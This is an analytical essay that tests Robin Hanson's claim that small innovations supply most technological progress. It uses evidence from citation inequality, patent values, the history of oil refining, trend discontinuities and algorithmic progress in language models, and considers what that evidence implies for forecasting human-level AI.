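By these numbers, citations look somewhat more uneven in AI than in other research, which is mild evidence against Hanson's prediction. The AI conferences should look more even than the field as a whole, since Franceschet found less inequality within single journals and conferences than across all of computer science. Yet their Gini coefficients mostly exceed the 0.58 for single journals. The difference in concentration could be large. In a lognormal distribution with a Gini of 0.7, the top 1% of papers get 19% of citations and the top 10% get 57%.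 At 0.8, those shares are 30% and 70%.

It is much less clear that recent breakthroughs are the cause. Computer science citations were already very uneven in 1999. Ma and colleagues found no steady rise in unevenness at the conferences they studied, and at most of them citations were spread most evenly around 2019 to 2021. Lu and colleagues did find a break in 2017, the year researchers at Google introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's large language models. But they counted each year's citations to papers of every age, so their measure partly reflects how much researchers keep citing the same old papers. They also did not calculate it for other fields, which may have seen a similar rise.

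Many of the most cited papers are about machine learning. In April 2025, Bela reported in the *South China Morning Post* that a *Nature* analysis had found the most cited paper of the century to be the one on ResNet, a method for training very deep networks to recognise images. The Transformer paper came seventh, according to the University of Toronto's *Four papers authored by U of T scholars*. The size of the field may explain part of this. When the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio reached one million citations, Scientific American quoted Kaiming He, who co-wrote the ResNet paper, as saying that the achievement highlighted how much machine learning had grown in popularity. A field with many more papers generates many more citations, so its leading papers can top a worldwide list without having an unusual share of their own field's total. Dividing each paper's citations by its field's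 average, as Hanson's test requires, would remove this effect.

### Whether citations measure size

Even a perfect version of the test would measure citations, and the link between citations and the size of an advance is loose.

Papers gain citations partly because they already have them. In Golosovsky's model, some authors find a paper directly, while others copy the citation from the reference lists of papers they have read, so two papers of equal merit can end up with very different citation counts because one got an early lead. *Beyond Content* (Jie, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied 17,942 papers from three top machine learning conferences and linked differences in citations to the authors' positions in collaboration networks. *Conference Paper Choices Under Fire* describes a study of papers accepted to the 2014 NeurIPS conference, in which reviewers' quality scores correlated little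 with later citations, though this may be because the reviewers misjudged the papers.

*Nature*'s rankings give reasons to doubt that citation counts measure the size of an advance. A 2015 review article called "Deep Learning" is 16th on its list, though it summarised a field and wasn't meant to report a new advance. *Nature* also ranked references by how often papers published in 2023 cited them. Depending on the database, ResNet had about 20,000 to 33,000 citations that year and the Transformer paper about 9,000 to 19,000. Few people would conclude that ResNet contributed nearly twice as much as the Transformer to the language models of 2023. ResNet's count shows how many researchers used or mentioned it, including many who work on images.

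These effects mostly exaggerate differences between papers, but others shrink them. One known bias on Franceschet's list is that researchers stop citing an idea once everybody knows it, which holds down the counts of the most successful ideas. In an addition to his post, Hanson raised the possibility that citations might depend only on an advance's rank within its field, so that the biggest advance of the year gets the same share of citations whether it is slightly bigger than the next one or a hundred times bigger. An innovation that supplied 91% of a technology's progress would then look the same in citation data as one that supplied 28%. Every field would have the same citation curve however lumpy its progress was, so finding that machine learning has a typical curve would not be evidence of how lumpy its progress is.

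Hanson thought this unlikely and wanted clear evidence that fields vary in lumpiness. The exceptions that Waltman and colleagues found also count against it, since a pure ranking rule would not allow them. But in the 2019 interview he granted that lumpiness may vary between fields "in some more fundamental sense" that citations do not show. This weakens his test considerably. The more alike fields look, the more reason there is to suspect that the curve describes how academics cite rather than how knowledge advances.

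Citations needn't go as far as pure ranking to mislead. Suppose they rise with some power k of an advance's size. The log variance of the sizes is then 1.3/k², and the common curve is compatible with very different kinds of progress:

| How citations grow with size | Progress from the top 1% | Progress from the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| As the square root of size (k = ½) | 48% | 84% |
| In proportion to size (k = 1) | 12% | 44% |
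| As the square of size (k = 2) | 4% | 24% |

Hanson's premise is plainly false in the first row, where an advance 100 times as big gets only 10 times the citations, and plainly true in the last row. The citation data don't show which row is right, so his reading of them depends on assuming that citations are close to proportional to the size of an advance.

Citation counts leave out unpublished work. Commenters on Overcoming Bias objected that companies and armed forces have strong reasons to keep their most important progress secret. The reply was that people who called recent progress in machine learning lumpy were themselves pointing to published results, so published results were a fair place to test their claim. That is a good answer to those people, but it doesn't show that published papers are representative. The bias could go either way, since a company might hide a breakthrough,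 or its engineers might make thousands of small improvements that nobody writes up.

### From citations to a date

Citation counts give almost no information about when human-level AI will arrive. Dividing citation counts by the field's average removes information about how fast the field is moving, so a field ten years from its goal can have the same curve as one two centuries away. The data also cover only past advances. As another commenter on the post pointed out, a lack of lumpiness so far may just mean that AI hasn't yet reached a threshold beyond which it can improve itself.

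If citations tracked the size of advances, they could help us estimate how predictable the arrival date of human-level AI is. Suppose advances arrive at random at a known average rate, and human-level AI needs as much progress as 100 average-sized advances provide. If all advances are the same size, the standard deviation of the arrival time is about 10% of the average wait. If sizes vary like citations on the common curve, the variance of the arrival time is larger by a factor of e^1.3, or 3.7, and the standard deviation rises to 19%. A Gini of 0.69, the peak that Lu and colleagues found, corresponds to a log variance of about 2.1 and a standard deviation of 28%.

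If these figures are right about how much more uneven advances are in AI than in other fields, a forecast of 200 years should have a standard deviation of about 56 years instead of 38, and a forecast of 10 years should have one of 2.8 years instead of 1.9. The citation data fit the 200-year and 10-year forecasts equally well.

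## What patents and industrial histories show about the size of innovations

Hanson thought the value of patents might test his premise more directly than paper citations do. Economists have collected plenty of data on patent values, and detailed histories of how particular industries cut their costs. He has this literature in mind when he writes that most of the value in innovation comes from small innovations, but its findings are more mixed than he suggests. Researchers studying who made money from innovation mostly find that a few winners took nearly all of it, while those studying how a technology developed over several decades mostly find that improvements accumulated steadily.

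### Who made the money

*Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation* (Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies, 2000) makes the widest comparison, covering eight datasets on what innovations earned for their owners. The tail exponent in the table is the α of a power law fitted to roughly the most valuable quarter of each sample.

| Sample | Number | Measure of value | Share of the top tenth | Tail exponent |
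|---|---|---|---|---|
| German inventions, patented in Germany | 772 | Survey and interviews | 88% | 0.87 |
| US inventions, patented in Germany | 222 | Survey and interviews | 81–85% | 0.43 |
| Harvard patent licences | 118 | Royalties, 1977–1995 | 84% | 0.71 |
| Six universities' patent licences | 350–466 a year | Royalties in each year, 1991–1994 | 92–93% | 0.61–0.65 |
| Startups, first sample | 383 | Gain on investment | 62% | 0.97 |
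| Startups, second sample | 670 | Gain on investment | 59% | 0.90 |
| Technology companies after listing on the stock market | 110 | Share value in 1995 | 62% | 0.82 |
| New drugs of the 1970s | 98 | Discounted profits | 55% | 1.22 |
| New drugs of 1980–1984 | 66 | Discounted profits | 48% | 1.36 |

If these figures measure the size of innovations, Hanson's premise is wrong for patents and doubtful for everything else. The smaller 80% of items supply more than half of the total only if α is above about 1.76, and α is well below that in every sample. Even if "small" means everything outside the top tenth, small items supply more than half of the total only for the later drugs, where they account for 52% of the profits.

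The true concentration is probably even higher. The two patent surveys cover only inventions whose owners paid DM 16,075 in renewal fees to keep the patent for its full term, so they leave out patents that owners let lapse because they weren't worth the fees. The drug figures apply the same profit margin to every drug, and best-sellers plausibly had higher margins.

Scherer and Harhoff (2000) concluded in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes* that governments funding research face outcomes so unequal that even a large portfolio of projects has an unpredictable total. Anyone forecasting a technology by adding up its expected innovations would have the same problem. With α at 0.43, as for the US inventions, the total value of a long list of innovations is on average only about 1.8 times the value of the largest one.

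That calculation assumes a pure power law, but Scherer and colleagues found that a lognormal usually fitted better. Silverberg and Verspagen, in *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, used statistical methods designed for extreme values and argue that the tail is heavier than a lognormal allows. Their data were large sets of European and US patents, with importance measured by citations, as well as a small set on CT scanners and valuations of Dutch, British and Harvard patents. The disagreement matters because the average over enough patents settles to a stable value under a lognormal, however unequal, but not under a power law with α below 1.

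Patent earnings are also more concentrated than citations. The tail exponents for computer science papers were 1.4 to 1.8, about twice those for most of the patents. If the sizes of the advances behind those papers followed a typical patent exponent of 0.7, citations would rise only as about the square root of size, and Hanson's premise would plainly be false. But a patent's earnings depend on much more than the size of the advance.

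The stock market sample suggests that returns depend on more than the size of the original innovation. Scherer and colleagues calculated the return on $1,000 invested in each of 110 technology companies that went public between 1983 and 1986. By the end of 1995 the portfolio would have been worth $534,580, with 39% of it in three companies: Adobe, Concord Computing and Amgen. The inequality took years to develop. α for all the surviving companies fell from 0.96 in 1987 to 0.47 in 1995. Share prices moved more or less at random from month to month, and random percentage changes that compound for long enough will produce a few giants even among companies that started out equal. A company that lasts a decade also keeps improving what it sells, so a giant's value may come largely from small innovations made after the one that launched it.

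Technical success and failure explain little of the inequality. Scherer and colleagues used success rates from a study of research projects at 16 companies, in which 57% of projects met their technical goals, 65% of those reached the market, and 74% of those earned an adequate return. They simulated projects that faced these risks but all had the same profit potential. The top tenth took 24% of the profits, compared with 48% or more in every real sample. The rest of the inequality must have other sources, such as differences in market size, so a patent that earns a hundred times as much as another needn't represent a hundred times the technical progress.

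### How oil refining got cheaper

Industrial histories avoid this problem by measuring what a technology does with its inputs. The most informative, *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry* (Enos 1962), covers cracking, in which refiners split the large molecules of heavy oil into smaller ones to make petrol. The first commercially successful process, named after William Burton of Standard Oil, started up in 1913, and eight more had followed by 1950.

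Enos divided the history of each process into two phases. The first runs from the original invention to the first commercial plant. In the second, refiners improved the process by building larger units, borrowing advances from other industries and learning to run the plants better. He then compared how much labour, fuel, raw material and capital four of the processes needed to produce enough petrol for a given amount of transport.

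Labour requirements show the pattern best. The first Burton plant needed 56 hours of work per unit of output, and by 1922 improvements had cut this to 9.1. The first plant to use its successor, the Tube and Tank process, needed 12.3 hours, more than a mature Burton plant. Sixteen years of improvements cut that to 4.4. The first plant to use the French inventor Eugene Houdry's catalytic cracking process needed 4.7 hours, slightly more than a mature Tube and Tank plant. The first fluid catalytic cracking plant, in 1942, needed 0.8 hours, and by 1955 the figure was 0.4.

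Taking logarithms turns these successive factors into amounts that add up, so it is possible to work out from Enos's figures how much of each saving came from improving a process and how much from switching to a new one:

| Input | Total reduction, 1913–1955 | Share from improving a process | Share from switching to a new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 140 to 1 | 72% | 28% |
| Fuel | about 13 to 1 | 80% | 20% |
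| Raw material | about 4 to 1 | 99% | 1% |
| Capital, in current dollars | about 2.5 to 1 | 49% | 51% |

These shares probably understate the improvements. Enos had no figures for a mature Houdry plant, so any improvements made to that process between 1938 and 1942 count here as part of the switch to the fluid process. Inflation also distorts the capital figures, because the cost of building refineries more than doubled between 1942 and 1955.

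This is about the best evidence for Hanson's premise, and Enos himself concluded that improvement mattered at least as much as invention. But his figures don't break the improvement phase into individual changes, so a few large ones could account for most of the gains. The figures also start with the first Burton plant, so they leave out the gains from the step that made commercial cracking possible.

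### Rayon, locomotives and the wider economy

In *The Sources of Increased Efficiency*, Hollander (1965) used thirty years of cost records from DuPont's rayon plants and found that technical change accounted for a very high proportion of the gains in efficiency. This supports only part of Hanson's argument, because technical changes can be large or small.

Hanson's favourite example is the locomotive. He told AI Impacts that he remembered a series showing the best locomotive at each date since about 1800, in which progress was "pretty smooth" and the biggest jumps made up a small fraction of the total, but he gave no figures. Even a complete series would describe only the engine, and railways also gained a lot from steel rails, power brakes, automatic couplers and better rolling stock.

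In *How Destructive is Innovation?*, Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow (2016) used data on jobs at all private non-farm firms in the United States from 1983 to 2013 to estimate where productivity growth comes from. There is no list of all the innovations these firms made, so they inferred them from changes in employment. In their model, a firm that improves its own product grows a little, while a firm that brings out a better version of a rival's product takes over the rival's sales, which moves many jobs at once. The data contained too many small changes in employment for replacing rivals' products to be the main source of growth.

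| Source of productivity growth | 1983–1993 | 1993–2003 | 2003–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms improving their own products | 59% | 64% | 73% |
| Firms improving on rivals' products | 28% | 28% | 23% |
| Entirely new products | 13% | 9% | 5% |

The average improvement in the first decade made a product 7.5% better. This is only limited support for Hanson, because the study is mostly about who innovates. Garcia-Macia and colleagues assumed that firms' improvements to their own products and to their rivals' products have the same distribution of sizes. The growing share of improvements to firms' own products is therefore no evidence that innovations were small or getting smaller. They also assumed the general shape of that distribution. The largest tenth of improvements supplies about a third of the total, measured in logarithms, which is much less concentrated than any of the samples of profits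 and royalties.

A bigger difficulty is deciding what counts as one innovation. Suppose cheap computers allow ten thousand firms to make their products 7% better. In the model, these would count as ten thousand modest improvements by established firms, while a historian of technology might see one enormous invention and its consequences. Both descriptions are accurate, and the employment data give no reason to prefer either.

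### Large inventions and the improvements that follow

The economic historian Joel Mokyr distinguishes *macroinventions*, which are radically new ideas without clear precedent, from *microinventions*, which are smaller steps that improve, adapt or cheapen existing techniques. In Mokyr's account, microinventions supply most of the gains in productivity, but they run into diminishing returns unless a new macroinvention provides something new to improve.

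Oil refining fits this well. Each of Enos's improvement phases ended at about the time a new process appeared, when the old one had almost stopped improving. The new process often had little or no advantage at first, and its value lay mostly in how far people could improve it. According to *Evaluation of Improvements in Petroleum Refining Technology*, fluid cracking was no more profitable than existing processes in 1942. Refiners realised its potential over the next fifty years through many improvements, none as ingenious as the original idea.

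The studies of industry and the belief in great inventions are compatible only because they answer different questions. Adding up the savings phase by phase gives most of the credit to improvements. Asking what would have happened without catalytic cracking gives much more credit to the invention, because labour per unit fell eleven-fold between the last Tube and Tank plants and the fluid plants of 1955, and all of that fall depended on catalysts. Hanson is right that big ideas need many small complements, but the complements also need the big ideas, so there is no unique way to divide the credit between them.

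Whether the existing line of development can reach the goal matters more for an arrival date than how the credit is divided. If it can, the date depends on how much improvement remains and how fast it comes. If it can't, someone has to find a new macroinvention first, and then people have to improve it. Enos's data suggest that this improvement can take a long time. In his sample of 35 innovations from many industries, the average interval between invention and first commercial use was 13.6 years. The median was 8, and the intervals ranged from one year for Freon refrigerants to 79 for the fluorescent lamp. Most of these innovations were physical products that needed factories, so software should generally be quicker. Still, the long intervals make it less plausible that a single insight would deliver a finished technology the following year.

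### Sudden jumps in technological trends

Another way to look for large innovations is to check a technology's record for jumps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) does this systematically for 38 trends in about 21 areas, including bridge spans, explosives, ship sizes and book production.

The researchers measured each jump in years of earlier progress. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so the jump is 95 years. They called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if it clearly departed from any reasonable continuation of the trend.

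They found 88 jumps of ten years or more. Of these, 39 were large, but only 14 of the large ones were also robust. Ten events produced all 14, including the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, nuclear weapons, and a superconductor that worked above 90 kelvin.

On average, large robust jumps supplied 14% of the total progress in a trend. In the 12 trends that had at least one, they supplied 38%. AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these figures are more of a loose upper bound than an estimate for technology in general. The other 86% includes jumps worth less than a century of progress, and much larger jumps in trends too noisy for the researchers to be sure of them, so it did not all come from small steps.

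The size of a jump in years also depends heavily on the trend it is compared with. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of a steady exponential trend in the size of British warships. But Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, points out that warships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and that the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

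It was also a commercial failure, which is fairly typical. Most of the jumps were in measures of a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size or a building's height. The 16 trends of this kind had an average of 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Six trends came closer to measuring what a product is for, such as the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day. They had two jumps between them, neither large. The first transatlantic telegraph was a jump of about 2,000 years in the speed of sending a very short message, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words.

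This favours Hanson, because human-level AI depends on very broad ability and a single impressive feature wouldn't be enough. But the numbers are small, and Grace notes that they come from a rather miscellaneous set of topics.

### Which measure suits a capability threshold

The arrival date depends on how far each innovation moves a whole system towards being able to do nearly every human task. Private returns are a poor guide to this, and would have ranked two oil-cracking inventions in the wrong order. Houdry's work, which Enos described as the most heroic invention in the history of cracking, returned about $39 million on $11 million invested. The Tube and Tank process, one of four rather similar ones introduced within a few years of each other, returned around $300 million on $3.5 million. Enos warned that his return figures were very crude, and the $300 million figure doesn't deduct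 the cost of plants and equipment, but the gap is wide.

Single patents are also the wrong unit, because they usually cover a narrow piece of technology and many products need several. Scherer and colleagues suggest this as a reason why profits are less concentrated among drugs than royalties are among patents. The performance of a whole technology, measured in physical terms as Enos and AI Impacts did, is the closest match to progress in AI. Measures of that kind support Hanson's premise fairly well.

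How predictable the date is depends heavily on how unequal the advances are. Suppose again that human-level AI requires progress equal to 100 average-sized advances. If the advances are as unequal as the profits from new drugs and follow a lognormal distribution, the standard deviation of the arrival time is 21 to 27% of the average wait. That is 2 to 3 years for an average wait of 10 years, and 43 to 54 years for an average wait of 200. If they are as unequal as the German patents, the method fails because the date depends almost entirely on when a few very large advances occur.

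A good measure of performance can jump even when the underlying technology is improving smoothly, if the technology must pass some threshold before it can be counted. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour. Grace calculates that crossing the Atlantic at that speed would have put it only about six years ahead of the trend for ocean liners. But no aeroplane could stay in the air for the necessary 1,600 miles or so until 1919. By then aeroplanes were much faster, and all of that progress entered the record for transatlantic speed at once, as a jump of about 350 years.

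Human-level AI has the same kind of entry requirement by definition, since a system that lacks some essential ability doesn't qualify, however good it is at everything else. When it gains that ability, it may already be far above human level in most other ways. This would look abrupt to anyone watching only for human-level AI, but it needn't surprise people who follow the separate abilities. Grace argues that a careful observer could have predicted the next great jump in transatlantic speed, the intercontinental missile of 1957, by noticing that rockets were improving faster than aeroplanes and that any rocket able to cross an ocean has to be extremely fast.

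Estimating a date from past progress is also risky because the rate of progress can change sharply. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one fairly sharp change in rate, and in 14 of those, such a change coincided with a jump. The new rate often mattered more than the jump. In 1956 a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, put the airspeed record 19 years ahead of its trend. After that, the record rose by 129 miles an hour each year instead of 16. Just before that flight, raising the record by 1,600 miles an hour would have taken 100 years at the old rate. The jump would have saved 19 of those years, and the faster rate would have cut the remaining 81 to about 10.

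Rates can change like this without any large jump. AI Impacts found that the land speed record never got more than ten years ahead of steady progress. But around the time of the first jet-propelled cars, its rate of increase went from 1.8 miles an hour per year to 164, which cut the time needed to add 100 miles an hour from 56 years to about seven months.

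## How much each innovation added to language models

Enos measured progress in oil refining by how much labour and fuel each process needed for the same output. A similar measure for language models uses training compute as the input. A new method's compute-equivalent gain is the compute the old method needs to reach some level of performance, divided by the compute the new method needs to reach the same level. If the new method needs half as much, the gain is 2.

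Performance here usually means loss, a score that falls as a model gets better at predicting the next piece of text. In theory, successive gains should multiply, so the natural way to divide the credit is by log share, the logarithm of each gain divided by the logarithm of the total. If the total gain is 100-fold, one tenfold gain has a log share of ln 10/ln 100, or half. About 13 separate 1.2-fold gains would have the same share.

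In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of language models. They estimated that between 2012 and 2023 better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000, halving it about every eight months. Their statistical approach gave a total but didn't identify which innovations produced it. A factor of 22,000 could come from 55 improvements by a factor of 1.2 each, which is the kind of pattern Hanson would expect, or from roughly four tenfold breakthroughs and a doubling.

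### Removing one part at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the causes. They relied partly on ablation, which means removing or reversing one component of a system and measuring how much worse it gets. This is close to the test Hanson suggested to AI Impacts, of varying the architecture separately from the effort. They took a very small transformer, with 3.6 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and compared modern components with older alternatives:

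| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising signals before each block of the network instead of after it | 1.87 |
| A newer optimiser (AdamW), the rule that adjusts the parameters during training | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding, a newer way to represent word order | 1.44 |
| A newer activation function (SwiGLU) | 1.17 |
| A simpler form of normalisation (RMSNorm) | 1.09 |
| A newer schedule for the learning rate | under 1.05 |

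None of these reaches 2, which seems to support Hanson, but the gains don't simply multiply when combined. Gundlach and colleagues reversed four components at once to build a "retro" transformer like those of 2017. If the separate gains had multiplied, the modern version would have been 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because the old engine doesn't suit the other parts, so the test would overstate how much the modern engine contributes.

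The combined gain was also smaller than the separate gains predicted over the longer period. The modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older design that reads text one piece at a time, but multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7 times. The size of the shortfall is uncertain, because measuring from individual training runs rather than fitted curves gives 2.7 instead of 1.33 for the four components, and 5.9 instead of 7.9 overall. Still, many small improvements may together yield much less than their separate measurements suggest.

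Dividing 7.9 by 1.33 leaves a factor of about 6 for replacing the LSTM with an early transformer, so that one change accounted for most of the gain even in these tiny models.

Gundlach and colleagues then added rough estimates from other research for innovations they hadn't tested. Mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, might contribute a factor of 2, better datasets a factor of 3, and better ways of cutting text into pieces a factor of about 1.6. That brings the total to 76, which is still 290 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' estimate.

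### How one idea keeps producing gains

They attribute most of the gap to scale-dependent innovations, whose compute-equivalent gain changes as training compute increases. They trained transformers and LSTMs of various sizes and measured how quickly each design's loss fell towards 1.9, which they took to be the lowest possible loss on that text. The loss above 1.9 fell in proportion to C^(−0.093) for transformers and C^(−0.067) for LSTMs, where C is training compute.

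The small difference between these exponents matters a lot over many orders of magnitude of compute. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The transformer's advantage is the ratio of the LSTM's compute to its own, so it grows as C^0.39 and more than doubles each time compute rises tenfold. In the experiments, the advantage was 7.9-fold at around 10¹⁵ FLOPs and 29-fold at around 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolation gives about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017. At those of 2023 it gives 352-fold, even for a transformer with older components and a poor balance between model size and data.

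Correcting that balance is the other scale-dependent change. A developer with more compute can build a larger model, train it on more text, or do some of each. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of the increase into size. With ten times the compute, their rule makes the model 5.4 times as large and gives it 1.9 times as much text. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. The formula that Gundlach and colleagues derived for the benefit of switching gives these values:

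| Training compute | Gain from Chinchilla scaling |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ FLOPs | 1.0 |
| 10²¹ FLOPs | 1.8 |
| 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, their figure for 2023 | 3.7 |
| 10²⁴ FLOPs | about 18 |

The correction gave no benefit at 10¹⁹ FLOPs, which helps explain why people took two years to find it. Byrnes (2026) adds in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that finding the mistake required a series of very large and expensive training runs.

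At the compute of 2023, the extrapolated total is 3,360. The log share of the transformer is ln 352/ln 3,360, or 5.86/8.12, and the other shares follow in the same way:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Log share |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with transformers | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else, mostly mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 12% |

A single replacement accounts for 72% of the saving in compute for language models, whereas in oil refining 72% of the saving in labour came from improving existing processes. If these figures are roughly right, Hanson's premise is false for the efficiency of language models between 2012 and 2023.

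The transformer's advantage was modest in small experiments and grew to a factor of 352 as companies trained larger models. The compute used for notable models has grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, at this rate, a transformer's efficiency relative to an LSTM improves by about 63% a year, even without new inventions. Relative to an ordinary modern transformer, the same series of models shows only a one-off twofold improvement, from mixture-of-experts. A rare breakthrough can therefore look like years of steady small improvements to someone who sees only the trend.

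Hanson said that an architecture 100 times better could put whoever found it far ahead of everyone else. By these estimates, the transformer was almost that much better at 2017 compute levels, but its inventors published the design, so everyone could use it. Although the transformer was a single large advance, the progress that followed was gradual and depended on how fast companies increased their compute.

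For forecasts of the arrival date, this means that growth in compute and progress in methods are linked. On Gundlach and colleagues' account, the transformer's advantage would stop growing if compute did. By their count, everything else improved efficiency by only about 9% a year over the 11 years. A forecaster who treats compute and methods as independent would expect methods to keep improving at the same rate even if compute stopped growing.

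### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters and took roughly 10¹⁷ FLOPs to train, so the conclusion about 2023 extends a trend across about five more orders of magnitude of compute. Gundlach and colleagues recalculated the total of 3,360 with the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, holding fixed the loss measured at 10¹⁶ FLOPs. The results ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still supplied most of the gain in every version, so the ranking is much more reliable than the total.

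The LSTM may also be better than it looks. Developers spent years learning how to scale transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on scaling LSTMs. Similar comparisons had long led researchers to think an older optimiser was inherently worse for transformers, until better settings almost closed the gap. So some of the 352 might come from many small discoveries about how to train transformers. The experiment can't separate these from the original idea, because it swaps one whole design for another.

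Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000 is about 6.5 times 3,360. Better data or many untested small innovations could explain the gap. Even if small improvements explained all of it, Hanson's premise would still fail, because the transformer would have a log share of 59%, down from 72%, and small improvements, including the earlier factor of 2.6, would supply about 28% of the total.

The 22,000 figure may be wrong. In a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, Ho concedes that his statistical model assumed every developer had equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false, and that correcting this might greatly lower the estimated growth rate. He accepts that scale dependence probably explains a good part of the measured progress, though he is wary of relying on one paper that extrapolates so far. He also points out that AI capabilities improved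 over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than scale dependence would.

One commenter on Byrnes's post doubted that Ho and colleagues' method would lead them to mistake scaling for new ideas, because their sample included models trained with similar compute in different years. In principle, this let them tell the two apart. But the commenter added that later models tended to be larger, which makes the results very noisy.

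The experiments stop at methods from mid-2023 and leave out everything developers do to a model after the main stage of training. These omissions matter because some of the later gains were large. The review for Epoch AI cites an estimate that a single technique applied after the main stage usually improves a model as much as 5 to 30 times the training compute would. It also cites an estimate that early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, brought a gain equivalent to about ten times the training compute on certain benchmarks. If these estimates are right, large advances continued after the transformer. But the figures leave out the extra compute a reasoning model uses each time it answers.

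### Improvements in data

An experiment from September 2026 suggests a different main cause. The experimenters paired representative model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same period and trained small models on the combinations, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOPs. They scored each model on ten fairly easy sets of questions because loss isn't comparable between models trained on different text.

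At the largest scale, switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one produced a 12.0-fold gain, and switching from the 2019 model design to the 2025 one produced a 3.7-fold gain. On a log scale, data accounted for 66% of the two gains combined and model design for 34%. Here too the gains seem to have overlapped. Their product is 44, but changing data and design together produced a gain of about 1.57-fold a year, or 15-fold over six years.

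This result conflicts with the 72% for transformers less than it seems to. The comparison began in 2019, when the transformer was already two years old, so it could not capture the largest step in Gundlach and colleagues' account, and their study included no experiments on data. After a big new idea, the remaining progress naturally consists of improvements to that idea and to its inputs, as it did in oil refining.

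It is harder to say whether the gain from data came in many small steps. The average was about 1.5 a year, and each new dataset involved many separate decisions about which pages to collect, how to extract the text, and what to throw away. The amount of work involved also suggests many small contributions. According to the review for Epoch AI, one supplier of training data had over $1 billion in revenue, and OpenAI and Anthropic were spending billions of dollars on data.

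But the gains were uneven. One of the later datasets did worse than the 2019 one, perhaps because it included a lot of legal, medical and scientific text that the test questions didn't cover. In a large comparison cited by Gundlach and colleagues, most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other, while the new dataset introduced in the comparison reportedly gave a tenfold gain. Much of the recent improvement may therefore come from the single technique of training a program to recognise useful text and keeping only that. Nobody seems to have measured how much each step in building a dataset contributes, as ablations do for model components.

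Some of the gains that seem to come from better data come from using data more effectively. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026), Gundlach looks at modern replications of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. A model trained on a newer dataset matched the largest GPT-2's score on one benchmark with less than a third of the text. But the original developers had probably repeated a small dataset many times and misjudged how much text the model needed. Gundlach guesses that better text alone, with the amount held fixed, was worth a factor of 2 to 4.

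The gain from data may also shrink with scale. Small models have little capacity, so the quality of their training text matters a lot. Large models have room for mediocre text as well, and filtering too strictly can leave them with too little to train on. If this is right, 12.0 overstates the importance of data for the most advanced models, just as 7.9 understates that of the transformer.

### What companies say they find

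Developers know more about their own gains than outsiders do, but they rarely publish them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave an unusually specific account in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025. He wrote that every leading company regularly finds ways to get the same performance for less money. These frequently cut the cost by a factor of about 1.2, sometimes by about 2, and once in a while by about 10. He guessed that the total reduction was a factor of about 4 a year.

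Most of these innovations are small, but whether they supply most of the value depends on how often the large ones come. A fourfold annual gain equals seven to eight successive 1.2-fold gains. Tenfold gains would supply 17% of the log progress if they came every ten years, 33% if they came every five, and more than half if they came more often than about once every 3.3 years. Amodei doesn't give a frequency, so his account is consistent with either Hanson's premise or its opposite.

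Byrnes doubts the total, because a fourfold improvement every year for seven years would give a factor of about 16,000, and he can't find anything like that in the published methods. He allows up to 3 for mixture-of-experts, 1.5 for the other changes Gundlach and colleagues studied, and 2 for those they didn't, which multiply to 9. Apart from the transformer itself and the correction to its scaling, he estimates that core training methods improved less than tenfold between 2018 and early 2026, or about 30% a year.

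Byrnes suspects that much of the rest is double counting. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity for useful calculation. It buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the figure falls to 40%. Engineers who bring it back to 60% might record a 1.5-fold gain, but they have only recovered what the company lost by expanding. A forecaster who multiplies that gain by the growth in chips will count the same progress twice. Byrnes gives a similar example in which new chips can do low-precision arithmetic more efficiently, and engineers adapt the training method to take advantage of it.

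The available figures fit this fairly well. A commenter on Byrnes's post listed the share of capacity that large training runs used, which varied between 30% and 55% from 2019 to 2025 with no strong upward trend. Engineers made many improvements over those years, but most were needed to keep up with larger clusters of chips. Small innovations like these may be necessary for progress without bringing human-level AI any sooner than the growth in compute already implies.

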